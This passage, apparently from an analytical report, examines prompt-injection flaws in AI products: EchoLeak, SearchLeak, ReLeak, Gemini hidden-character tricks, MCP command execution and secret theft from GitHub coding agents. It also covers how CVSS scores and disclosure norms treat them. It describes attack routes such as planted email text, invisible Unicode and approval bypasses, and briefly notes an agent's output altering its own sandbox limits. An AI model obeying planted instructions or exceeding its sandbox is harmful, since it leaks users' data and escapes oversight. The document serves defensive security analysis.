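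Neither change would make the model better at ignoring a stranger's instructions. According to Ravia, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4, so Microsoft was in much the same position as LangChain's developers, except that it could also improve its own classifier. Ravia thought that would be hard because a classifier needs many realistic examples of injections to learn from, and few good collections existed.

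The public record for CVE-2025-32711 contains almost no detail about the flaw, so customers needed Aim Labs' report to learn what had gone wrong. The record's description, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is a single sentence about "Ai command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information. It doesn't mention email or images, and the affected version is listed as a dash. Microsoft filed the flaw under CWE-74, the broad category NVD had used for LangChain, although GitLab had already used CWE-1427 four months earlier.

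Some automated tools also handle such records badly. EPSS, a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability in the next month, still gave EchoLeak a 7% chance in November 2026. That was higher than its estimate for about 94% of vulnerabilities, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw a year and a half earlier.

### Why people treated EchoLeak as a milestone

Ravia called EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. He acknowledged that earlier attacks had stolen data, but said they either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or could take only limited data. Reddy and Gujral made the broader claim that it was the first known case of prompt injection leading to actual data theft from an AI product in use.

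The broader claim is hard to accept, because Rehberger had already leaked a volunteer's ChatGPT conversation in a live demonstration in 2023. Reddy and Gujral discount earlier attacks because there were "no confirmed real-world breaches", but Microsoft said there were none from EchoLeak either. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's narrower claim is also debatable, because Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bard could begin when a victim asked an ordinary question and Bard retrieved a document that a stranger had shared. Aim Security also sold protection against such attacks and benefited from the attention.

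EchoLeak was still important for two reasons. Microsoft had expected injections and built defences against them, so the attack gave evidence of how well those defences worked together. Microsoft also published a CVE record rated critical for a hosted product it had already fixed, which showed that its 2024 initiative on cloud flaws extended to prompt injection.

### How EchoLeak scored 9.3

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1, which makes it Critical. The scoring formula assigns a number to each answer:

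| Question | Microsoft's answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a victim have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Harm to integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Harm to availability | None | 0 |

An eighth question, called scope, is whether the flaw harms anything beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component. Microsoft answered yes, which in CVSS terms is a "changed" scope. The answer determines which version of the formula applies.

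The first four values measure how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The three kinds of harm combine into one number, which is larger than any one of them but can never reach 1:

Combined harm = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

With changed scope, the formula converts this into an impact score as follows:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

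It then adds exploitability and impact, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the scope changed, and rounds up to the next tenth:

Score = 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

Now suppose that Microsoft had given the same answers except for scope. The impact formula is simpler and the extra 8% disappears:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217

Score = 3.887 + 4.217 = 8.104, which rounds up to 8.2

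EchoLeak would then have been rated High instead of Critical, which starts at 9.0, even though the attack and the stolen data would be the same. The rating depends on whether Copilot crosses a security boundary when it leaks an employee's files. It arguably does, because the mail and file services have their own access controls, which the attacker got around through Copilot. But Copilot already had permission to read everything it leaked, so one could also argue that it doesn't.

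NVD scored EchoLeak 7.5. Its assessment differed from Microsoft's only on scope, which NVD treated as unchanged, and integrity, where NVD recorded no harm and Microsoft recorded low harm.

They agreed, for instance, that the victim didn't have to do anything, even though the attack ran only after an employee asked Copilot a question. Microsoft's 2024 severity table didn't specify whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction, but here Microsoft treated it as normal use of the product. If Microsoft had answered that interaction was required and kept its other answers, the score would also have been 8.2.

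VulnCheck takes the other view in several of its records. In October 2026 it published CVE-2026-114107, about an agent called Vibe-Trading that followed instructions planted in web pages and documents. It recorded user interaction as required under CVSS 3.1. Under CVSS 4.0 it used the intermediate value "passive", which suits these attacks better because the victim takes part only by using the assistant as intended.

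### File names in coding tools

Coding assistants read whole projects, including files written by strangers, and many can also run commands. Two CVE records describe nearly the same flaw in these tools. In October 2025 the security company Tenable published CVE-2025-36730, for Windsurf. Windsurf added a file's name to the user's prompt, so an attacker could write instructions in the name. In June 2026 the Eclipse Foundation published CVE-2026-44688, for Eclipse Theia, whose AI agent read file and folder names without distinguishing them from system instructions.

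Tenable filed the Windsurf flaw and the Eclipse Foundation filed the Theia flaw under CWE-1427, and both gave the same CVSS 4.0 answers about how the attack works. The Windsurf flaw scored 4.6 and the Theia flaw scored 8.4. The scores differ only because Tenable rated the harm low in all three categories and the Eclipse Foundation rated it high. In Theia, a prompt-injected agent could leak data through images or run commands on the developer's computer, because those features remained available in projects the user had not marked as trustworthy. The Eclipse Foundation also filed the Theia flaw under CWE-829, which covers relying on functionality from an untrusted source.

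Theia's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.71.0. The record doesn't show whether they marked the names as untrusted or switched off the dangerous features in untrusted projects. Tenable lists Windsurf 1.10.7 as affected but gives no fixed version, so users can't tell from the listing whether upgrading would help.

Tenable named the model involved, Windsurf's SWE-1. Amazon's Kiro Web record, CVE-2026-136267, also lists five models from other companies as examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-coder-next. When a product offers a choice of models, the same planted text may work with one and fail with another. Amazon still attributed the flaw to Kiro's failure to clean up the content it processed. Fixing Kiro is safer than only removing the five models, because after a removal the flaw could return with the next model that behaved the same way.

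### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their attack, SearchLeak, combined three weaknesses in Copilot Enterprise Search. The first was that Copilot treated a search request in a web address as a prompt. An attacker could put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and Copilot would run them in the session of anyone who clicked it. According to Varonis's account, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, an attacker could steal data including emails, security codes, calendar entries and stored files.

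According to The Next Web, Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, and Varonis's findings became public later that month. Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files* describes the repair as a backend fix that required no action from customers. As with EchoLeak, the reported weaknesses were in how Microsoft's software handled text going to and from the model.

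Microsoft rated the flaw critical under its own system, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives CVSS scores of 6.5 (Medium) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from NVD. The scores may differ because Microsoft counted the click as required user interaction and NVD did not. NVD's CVSS metrics for EchoLeak produce a score of 7.5, and changing only user interaction to "required" lowers it to 6.5.

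Microsoft's own rating is also odd, because SearchLeak needed a click and so would have been rated only Important under the company's 2024 severity table. Microsoft may have changed its criteria since then, or decided that needing one click on a genuine Microsoft link didn't justify a lower rating.

SearchLeak also shows the limits of Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak. The company had closed the routes that Aim Labs found, but Copilot could still read an employee's mail and files, and attackers could still send it instructions by another route.

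### Safeguards that the model could switch off

Many CVE records from the second half of 2026 concern agents that can run commands. In several of these cases, the developers had built a safeguard but let the model control it.

| Product and record | What an attacker could do | Problem in the software | CVSS 4.0 | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379 | Run code on the agent's computer | A prompt could bypass human approval | 9.2 | 0.8.5 |
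| Amazon Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-115415 | Read passwords and keys | A prompt could turn off the masking of secrets | 5.9 | 0.8.6 |
| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | Run commands on the host computer | The model could confirm dangerous commands itself | 8.7 | None listed |
| Vibe-Trading, CVE-2026-114107 | Run commands with full privileges | No approval step or list of permitted commands | 8.7 | 0.1.7 |
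| LangAlpha, CVE-2026-109440 | Run commands in the agent's workspace and steal secrets | No approval step or list of permitted commands | 8.7 | None listed |
| Vikunja's veans, CVE-2026-123498 | Change a developer's files or run commands | Project titles appeared among the agent's instructions | 2.1 | 2.7.1 |

An approval step that the model can bypass offers little protection against injection, because an attacker who controls the model also controls the approval. Developers can fix this without improving the model by having ordinary code ask the user and refuse to continue without an answer. In the masking case, Amazon also told users to replace any credentials the agent could have seen, since upgrading doesn't stop an attacker from using a key they have already copied.

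A similar record, CVE-2026-44246, concerns nnU-Net, a medical imaging project that used Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could open a report, and the project's automation pasted the report's text into the prompt of an agent that could run commands. GitHub's record lists nnU-Net as the vulnerable product but not Claude, although Claude would have followed the instructions in a malicious report. The project fixed the flaw in nnU-Net version 2.4.1.

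### A chatbot that broke its own restrictions

CVE-2026-4399, published in March 2026 by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Millie, a chatbot from 1millionbot. A user could get the bot to give prohibited information or do tasks unrelated to its purpose by phrasing a question so that the answer "true" triggered a hidden instruction.

In every earlier case, an attacker gained data or control that belonged to someone else. With Millie, the attacker is the user, working in their own session, and the clearest victim is 1millionbot, which pays for the model usage. INCIBE mentions attackers using 1millionbot's resources and its OpenAI key for other work. It also describes the attack as evading restrictions the model learned in training, which makes it sound like a jailbreak. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI would probably all have refused the report under their public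 bounty rules unless the researcher showed that the bot had revealed private data.

INCIBE filed the flaw under CWE-1427 and scored it 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, the same score as the Vibe-Trading flaw, which let an attacker take full control of the computer running the agent. INCIBE reached that score by rating the harm to confidentiality as high. This would be reasonable if the "prohibited information" included customer records, but the description mentions no private data, and the phrase could equally refer to topics the bot was supposed to avoid. For a flaw in OpsTree's REMS that let a user extract the system prompt, VulnCheck rated the harm to confidentiality as low and gave a score of 5.3.

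The record also lists version 3.6.0 both as affected and as the version in which 1millionbot fixed the flaw, so a customer can't tell from it whether their copy is safe. It doesn't describe the fix, which may have been a change to the bot's instructions, an added filter or a switch to another model.

### How many records there are

The CWE listing kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, had 32 records under CWE-1427 in early December 2026. A related public listing had 19 in mid-October. That is a large increase in about seven weeks for such a small category, but it partly reflects how organisations choose labels and who is looking for flaws. VulnCheck published four of the ten records at the top of the December list.

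Two of those ten probably don't belong there. One is IBM's record for its IBM i operating system, and the other, CVE-2026-106020, is for an installer from Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment. The description in the Johnson Controls record combines the title of CWE-1427 with "Search Order Hijacking", an attack in which a program loads a malicious file from the wrong folder. That attack is usually labeled CWE-427, so someone may have typed an extra 1. The same mistake could explain IBM's record, because that flaw also involves a program loading the wrong code.

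The count also leaves out some of the most important cases, including EchoLeak and the LangChain flaw, because they are listed under CWE-74 instead of CWE-1427. It misses every flaw that a vendor fixed without publishing a record, such as the image leaks that Anthropic and Google fixed in 2023.

Counting CVE records would not show how many products are vulnerable to injection, even if the list were complete and correctly labelled, because one product can have several records. On 4 November 2025, Salesforce published four records under CWE-1427, two for each of two coding products. For each product, one record covered injected code and the other covered tampering with configuration files. Salesforce fixed the two problems in separate releases.

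## Whether a weakness of the model is a vulnerability of the product

### A case that few would dispute

After SearchLeak, researchers at Cato AI Labs found three more data leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The leaks, which they named ReLeak, needed no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes how the attacker's email sat unopened in an employee's inbox until the employee made an ordinary request that led Copilot to retrieve it. Copilot then sent private data to the attacker's server through an image's address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

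Almost everyone would agree that Microsoft had a vulnerability here, because a stranger could obtain private data, the employee did nothing unusual, and engineers could close each route. People dispute reports when no private data leaks, when the victim has to click on or approve something, or when nobody knows how to remove the cause. They tend to make one of five arguments.

### The model is supposed to follow instructions

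Vendors who call an injection "expected behaviour" rely on two premises. The first is that a language model is built to follow instructions in ordinary language, so it works as designed when it follows an injected one. The second is that a bug is something engineers can patch, and nobody can patch this tendency without making the model useless. If both premises are right, a report that a model followed an injected instruction does not describe a vulnerability.

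A product can be vulnerable even when every component works as it should, as the shop's database did in the SQL injection example. The user of an email assistant expects it to follow her instructions, not those of anyone who has her email address.

NVIDIA replies that the vulnerability therefore belongs to the application. That is a good defence for a company that supplies only a model, but not for Microsoft or Google when they sell the whole assistant.

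The premise about patching is weaker, because the CVE Program doesn't require a fix and vendors stopped the image leaks of 2023 without changing their models. Still, the lack of a fix is a sensible reason not to pay for a report, since a vendor that already knows its model sometimes follows injected instructions learns very little from one more example.

### Injection as a delivery mechanism

In November 2025 the bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that injection is usually just a way to deliver an attack. He had previously treated it as a vulnerability in its own right. He now reasons that the vulnerability is the root cause, which is what developers should fix. They may be unable to prevent injections, but they can control what the application does with the model's output. He estimates that about 95% of the time, the vulnerability is what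 the application lets an injected model do.

Thacker imagines an application much like the email assistant, in which a malicious email can cause three leaks. Two are the leaks through an image and through an outgoing email. In the third, the model fetches a web address that contains the stolen summary. Developers could prevent the third leak by letting the model open only addresses the user has supplied, but the other two would need separate fixes.

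The distinction affects what researchers earn. Thacker complains that some programme managers close reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, although the bugs need different fixes. The CVE Program's rules for counting vulnerabilities support his position. He advises researchers to give reports titles like "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

Thacker arguably picks the root cause for convenience. A model that reliably ignored instructions from strangers would stop all three leaks, so the model's weakness is at least as good a candidate for the root cause. If somebody built such a model, people would probably call the older models defective, although the attack would be the same. Thacker could accept all of this, and it would still make sense for him to call the repairable part the bug, because he is telling developers what to repair with the models they have.

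Some applications are harder to deal with because they have no part that can be repaired. Thacker's example is a system that reads security logs and decides which events deserve an alert. An attacker who can get text into the logs might make the model ignore a real attack. The company could have a person check every event, but then it wouldn't need the system. Thacker accepts that injection is itself the vulnerability in such cases, which he estimates are the remaining 5%. David C's example of the recruiter's software seems to be another. The share of such cases will grow if companies let models make more decisions unsupervised.

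Controls around the model can also fail. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security told a conference in June 2026 that lists of permitted commands had sometimes made attacks easier, because the agent already had permission to run what the attacker needed. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports other cases in which an agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In both situations a particular control was at fault, and a developer who follows Thacker's advice would treat that control as the bug. But the failures suggest that repairing the application is harder than it looks in his three examples.

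### Judging by the result

Piao and colleagues describe a simpler view, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Users rely on a product to keep their data private and prevent unauthorised changes. If an attacker makes the product fail at either, the product has a vulnerability, whatever method the attacker used.

This view fits the CVE Program's definition and lets security staff judge AI flaws by standards they already know, but it needs some limit. Suppose a phishing email persuades an employee to send her password to a stranger. The result is as bad as if a prompt injection had made her AI assistant send it, yet nobody would report a vulnerability in the mail program. A defender of the view can answer that the employee decided to send the password, whereas the assistant acted without her authority. That is a good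 answer, but it means the mechanism matters as well as the result.

The view also gives little guidance when the result is a bad answer. The policies that Piao and colleagues studied put harmful output in scope in only 45% of mentions and hallucination in 17%, far below the rate for violations of security goals. Most of the public AI incidents in the same study concerned content safety, so the policies often leave out of scope the kind of harm that the public most often records.

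### When the user clicked or approved

Another argument is that the victim is responsible, because by clicking on the link, trusting the folder or pasting the text, she approved the action and accepted its consequences. On this view, the harm came from her decision and not from a flaw in the product. Samoilenko accepted part of this argument in 2023, when he agreed that users should check what they paste into ChatGPT.

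Microsoft doesn't apply the argument to links. In January 2026 it patched Reprompt, an attack on Copilot that needed a single click. The attacker could then ask Copilot which files the victim had opened that day or where the victim lived, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft also patched CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 that the flaw's identifier is CVE-2026-24301. Someone who clicks on a link has agreed to open a page, but she hasn't agreed to share her files.

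The argument for holding the user responsible is stronger when the product asks a specific question and the user says yes. Thacker recommends approval steps as a possible remedy for all three of his leaks, so approval must sometimes shift responsibility. Whether it does should depend on what the user could see. She can make a real decision if the assistant shows her the full message and the recipient's address before sending. If it only asks whether to continue, she can't judge what she is approving, and the vendor has little basis for blaming her.

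### A risk to manage

David C's argument is about how to respond to prompt injection, a weakness that developers can reduce but not remove. He calls it a class of vulnerability, so he isn't arguing that vendors have nothing to report. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Designers should assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can use every tool the model can. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then search the rest of the mailbox, because the stranger can't. David C also suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right.

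A vendor could use "risk" as an excuse by mentioning injection in its documentation, releasing the product anyway and closing every report as a known risk. The people who lost their mail never agreed to that risk and may not have heard of it. David C's advice doesn't support such a vendor, because he asks for safeguards that work even when the model is fooled. Researchers can also still report specific failures when the general weakness is treated as a risk. If the vendor promises that the assistant never sends mail without approval, and a researcher finds a way around the approval step, the vendor has an ordinary bug to fix.

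### Eurostar's chatbot

On 22 December 2025 the security company Pen Test Partners published a report on the customer chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. It described four security issues:

- The website sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with each message, but the server's content filter checked only the latest one. A user could edit earlier messages to contain text that the filter would have blocked.
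- The researchers used prompt injection to extract the system prompt.
- The website displayed the model's answers as web code without cleaning them, so a user could make a script run in the chat page.
- The server accepted invented identifiers for conversations and messages, such as "1" or "hello".

Eurostar has since dealt with the issues, according to *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025). The company told City AM that the chatbot had never been connected to customer accounts and that no data had been at risk (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*).

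Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, disputed the word "vulnerability" on his site, mldangelo. He argued that a vulnerability requires an attacker to cross a security boundary, and that a report should demonstrate the harm. Getting past the filter only let users steer a public help chatbot that had no tools or privileged access. The system prompt was no great secret, since Anthropic and xAI publish theirs. He agreed that displaying unchecked web code was a real bug, but said the researchers had shown only that users could attack themselves.

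The two sides hardly disagree about what happened. Pen Test Partners conceded that the issues "weren't desperately serious", a phrase D'Angelo quotes. According to SiliconANGLE, the firm's main worry was that they could become serious if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle bookings or personal information. D'Angelo would have accepted a demonstration that an attacker could read another customer's chat, change a booking or run a script in someone else's session.

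D'Angelo seems right about the system prompt and the filter. A possible future feature is a good reason to fix them now, but it doesn't make the current chatbot dangerous. His standard is harder to apply to the invented identifiers. They might have given one customer access to another's conversation, but testing that would have been out of scope, so Pen Test Partners couldn't demonstrate the harm without breaking the rules. Eurostar could have run the test itself. If a policy forbids the test that would settle the question, the vendor can't fairly dismiss a report just because the researcher didn't run it.

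### Hidden characters in Gemini

Some characters in Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, are invisible on screen. Viktor Markopoulos, a security researcher at FireTail, used them to hide text in calendar invitations. The victim saw an ordinary meeting title, but Google's assistant, Gemini, also read the hidden text and told the victim that the meeting was optional. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which Markopoulos wrote as vict0ni, reports that hidden text could also replace the meeting's description, link and organiser in Gemini's answers. The attack worked even if the victim hadn't accepted the invitation.

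Google declined to treat this as a security bug. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, FireTail said Google declined because the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* took the reply to mean that users are responsible for protecting themselves, which goes further than the words BGR quotes.

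Google can't easily argue that the behaviour is impossible to patch, because ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique, although DeepSeek and Grok did not. Cyber Security News attributes the problem to software that passes every character to Gemini's model, including invisible ones. Ordinary code could remove the invisible characters before the text reaches the model. An attacker could still put false details in visible text, but the user might notice them.

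Google's better argument is that the attacker gains nothing until the victim acts on the false information, as in ordinary phishing. But the victim's caution is a poor safeguard here because she can't see the text that misled the assistant, whereas she could inspect a phishing email. Gemini also paraphrases the attacker's description of the organiser and presents it as if it had come from the calendar.

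Google did fix three other Gemini flaws that Tenable found, including one that could leak data. Its decisions are therefore consistent with its bounty rules, which distinguish data theft from bad content.

Microsoft took a different approach to a case in which no data leaked. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot alter a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, which then affected the next document. In *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), he thanks Microsoft for working with him on the analysis and mitigation. Microsoft made two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw, according to *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026).

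Måløy's attack is more serious than the calendar trick because it changes a stored file and can spread, but both attacks harm people by giving them false information. Someone who reads wrong figures in a report may be no worse off than someone who misses a meeting because Gemini called it optional. The harm from Måløy's attack is easier to recognise as a loss of integrity because a file has changed.

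### Four reports about Copilot

Microsoft rejected four reports about Copilot from the security engineer John Russell because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Russell made the dispute public in January 2026. According to HackingPassion, the reported problems included a system prompt leak, a way around file upload restrictions and command execution in Copilot's sandbox. TecnetOne says both direct and indirect injection could expose the system prompt.

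The answer follows from Microsoft's usual rule that an injection must affect someone other than the attacker, since nothing in these accounts shows that Russell reached another person's data. About a week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft patched Reprompt, which did expose other people's data.

According to HackingPassion, Russell also tried the methods on Anthropic's Claude, which refused all of them. This is evidence that Microsoft could have made Copilot more resistant, and it weakens any claim that every language model must be susceptible. It doesn't show that Copilot's behaviour harmed anyone, and a vendor can have good reasons to improve a product without having a vulnerability to announce.

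A sandbox is meant to let code run without affecting anything outside it, so running a command there may be harmless if the isolation works. AIAIAI.FYI reported that in one of the ReLeak attacks, nearly a year after Russell's report of running commands in the sandbox, a documented block on outgoing traffic from a Copilot sandbox failed. Russell's report would have deserved a different answer if the commands had reached other users' data or sent a victim's data out, which a test could have established.

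### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to tools. In an arrangement called STDIO, an application can start a tool as a separate program on the same computer and exchange text with it. The command that starts the tool comes from the application's configuration. The security company OX Security found that Anthropic's development kits would run any command in the configuration, even one that didn't start an MCP tool. An attacker who could change the configuration could therefore run commands on the machine.

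OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes this as a vulnerability in the design of MCP itself. OX Security had repeatedly asked Anthropic for a change that would protect every application built on the kits, but Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". OX Security also says that Anthropic defended the design as a secure default and considered checking input the developer's job. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, "expected" is the only word Anthropic has explicitly put on the record.

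Most of the attacks didn't use prompt injection. In many, the attacker entered a command through an application's web page. The clearest case of prompt injection involved Windsurf, a coding tool. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes how an attacker's web content could make Windsurf's assistant add a malicious tool to the configuration, after which the attacker's command would run without any action by the user. This flaw became CVE-2026-30615.

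The researchers found related problems in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those tools asked the user to approve the configuration change, so their makers didn't regard the problems as vulnerabilities. Cursor replied that the design was intentional and the user had to click "accept", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. OX Security objects that a user may approve the edit without knowing its contents or purpose. Cursor has the better argument if the approval screen makes the new command and its effect plain, but otherwise the click is weak evidence that the user understood the change.

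Anthropic's position has outside support. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that the security company ARMO argued STDIO is no more dangerous than common commands developers use to download other people's code. The feature is meant to run programs, so letting strangers choose the program is a flaw in the application, and several applications have fixed it. More than ten CVE records assign the flaw to individual applications, which fits the CVE Program's approach when a shared component can be used securely.

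On the other side, flyingpenguin cites Flowise, an application that tried to check its input by allowing only certain commands. OX Security got around the restriction by using the options of a permitted command. The author, who promotes his own security tool in the same post, concludes that leaving input checks to developers doesn't work. The example does show that checking commands is difficult. It also weakens the case for one of OX Security's proposed fixes, a list of permitted commands in Anthropic's kits, because a badly chosen list could fail in the same way. Another proposal, to start only tools declared in advance in a manifest, would avoid that problem by removing the free choice of commands.

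### Which cases divide the arguments

The table shows whether each argument supports calling a case a vulnerability of the product. It leaves out David C's argument, which concerns what to do about the weakness.

| Case | Expected behaviour | Delivery mechanism | Result | User responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail leaks without a click | Yes for the assistant, no for the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
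| Private data leaks after a click on a link | Yes for the assistant, no for the model | Yes | Yes | No, if any click counts as consent |
| A coding tool runs an attacker's command after approval | No | Depends on what the user could see | Yes | No |
| An assistant gives false details of a meeting | No | Yes, if code could have removed the hidden text | Depends on whether a false answer counts as harm | No, because the victim must still act |
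| A user extracts the system prompt | No | Only if the prompt holds secrets | Only if the prompt holds secrets | Does not apply |
| A user gets past a content filter | No | Only if the filter protects data or actions | Only if someone else comes to harm | Does not apply |

Whether extracting a system prompt counts as a vulnerability often depends on how the developer used the prompt. An attacker who extracts a prompt containing a password gets a secret, but learns little from one that only tells the model to be polite and stay on the subject of trains. If the developer relies on the prompt's secrecy to keep users away from private data, that is a mistake in the application, and a researcher can report it directly.

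The same reasoning applies to filters. D'Angelo asked whether Eurostar's filter enforced anyone's permissions, and that question is useful for other filters too. If a filter decides whether a user may see a customer's booking, it acts as an access control, and bypassing it is a security failure even if all it takes is a cleverly worded sentence. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing politics, by contrast, protects the company's reputation. The CVE Program's guidance on imperfect defences also allows specific implementation mistakes to count as vulnerabilities. Eurostar's failure to check earlier messages looks like such a mistake, but it had no demonstrated security impact.

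### Facts and costs

Better evidence would settle some of these disagreements. Eurostar could find out whether an invented identifier opened someone else's conversation, and Microsoft could establish what a command in Copilot's sandbox could reach. OX Security's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable MCP installations and its figure of 150 million downloads are also factual matters. Patch Day Alert notes that automated systems inflate download counts, so the download figure is a poor measure of how many people are exposed.

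Google and FireTail can agree on the facts of the Gemini dispute and still disagree about whether Google should remove invisible characters or users should be more suspicious. The approval screens in coding tools raise a similar question. A tool that explains every change and asks for approval each time is slower to use, but one that asks less often leaves more of the risk with its users.

A vendor that answers "expected behaviour" may mean that the researcher has misunderstood the product, which is a factual claim, or that the vendor understands the danger and wants somebody else to deal with it. The Register's opinion piece *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) accuses AI vendors of the second and says the work ends up with companies' IT staff and end users. OX Security makes the same complaint about MCP in a statement quoted by The Hacker News: "Shifting responsibility to implementers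 does not transfer the risk."

One reasonable rule is that whoever can prevent the harm with the least effort should do so. For the hidden characters, that is almost certainly Google, since its software can detect them and its users can't see them. For MCP, it is less clear who that is. One change by Anthropic could protect many applications at once, but it might also break applications that safely start tools with commands they choose themselves. OX Security also proposed an opt-in setting for dangerous commands, which would still let developers use them, but only by deliberate choice.

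The history of SQL injection supports safer defaults of this kind. David C recalls that the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL but few had dealt with the risk, and that a decade of breaches led to better defaults and approaches. Ordinary code determines which programs an MCP kit starts, and Anthropic could change that code even if nobody ever built a model that reliably ignored instructions from untrusted sources.

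## Disclosing a flaw that has no complete fix

Coordinated disclosure developed around flaws that someone can fix. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the older security norm as an embargo of a few months, during which researchers could still share the finding privately with others it affected. When a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can help them handle it together. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It takes reports, arranges fixes among the vendors and publishes a public notice, called an advisory, once the fixes are out.

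This arrangement assumes that a known vendor is responsible for the flaw, that the vendor can fix it, and that the secrecy will end. All three assumptions are doubtful for the email assistant. The assistant's vendor, the maker of its model, and the company that connected it to staff mailboxes each control part of the problem. The vendor can stop the assistant from loading outside images, but nobody can yet make the model ignore every instruction from a stranger. If the embargo lasts until the flaw is gone, a researcher could wait years to publish.

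She can set her own deadline instead. But then she may have to describe an attack that still works, and some of her readers will be attackers.

### Three coding agents on GitHub

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where developers store and collaborate on code. They propose changes through pull requests and report bugs as issues, and on a public project almost anyone can open either. Opening one can start automated workflows. These often hold secrets, such as API keys, which let a program use a paid service, and access tokens, which let it act on the project's code.

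All three agents worked inside such workflows. They read text from strangers and could run commands in the same environment that held the secrets. Guan found that planted text could make an agent look up the secrets and post them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. He called the method "Comment and Control" and tested it on the Google and GitHub agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents started automatically. The attack on GitHub's Copilot Agent began only when someone assigned the attacker's issue to the agent, but that person couldn't see the instructions because they were in a comment that GitHub doesn't display.

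Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic first, in October 2025. It affected Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks pull requests for security problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and that Guan confirmed it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100.

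Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", according to his account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Anthropic blocked the one command he had used to find the secrets and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objected that other commands could reach the same secrets, but he based this on his reading of the design and didn't attempt a full attack on the repaired version.

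Google paid $1,337 for the report on its Gemini CLI Action, according to both Guan and SecurityWeek, though The Next Web called the sum undisclosed. Google addressed the flaw by adding warnings to the agent's system prompt. The agent kept the same tools, so an attacker who got past the warnings could do as much damage as before.

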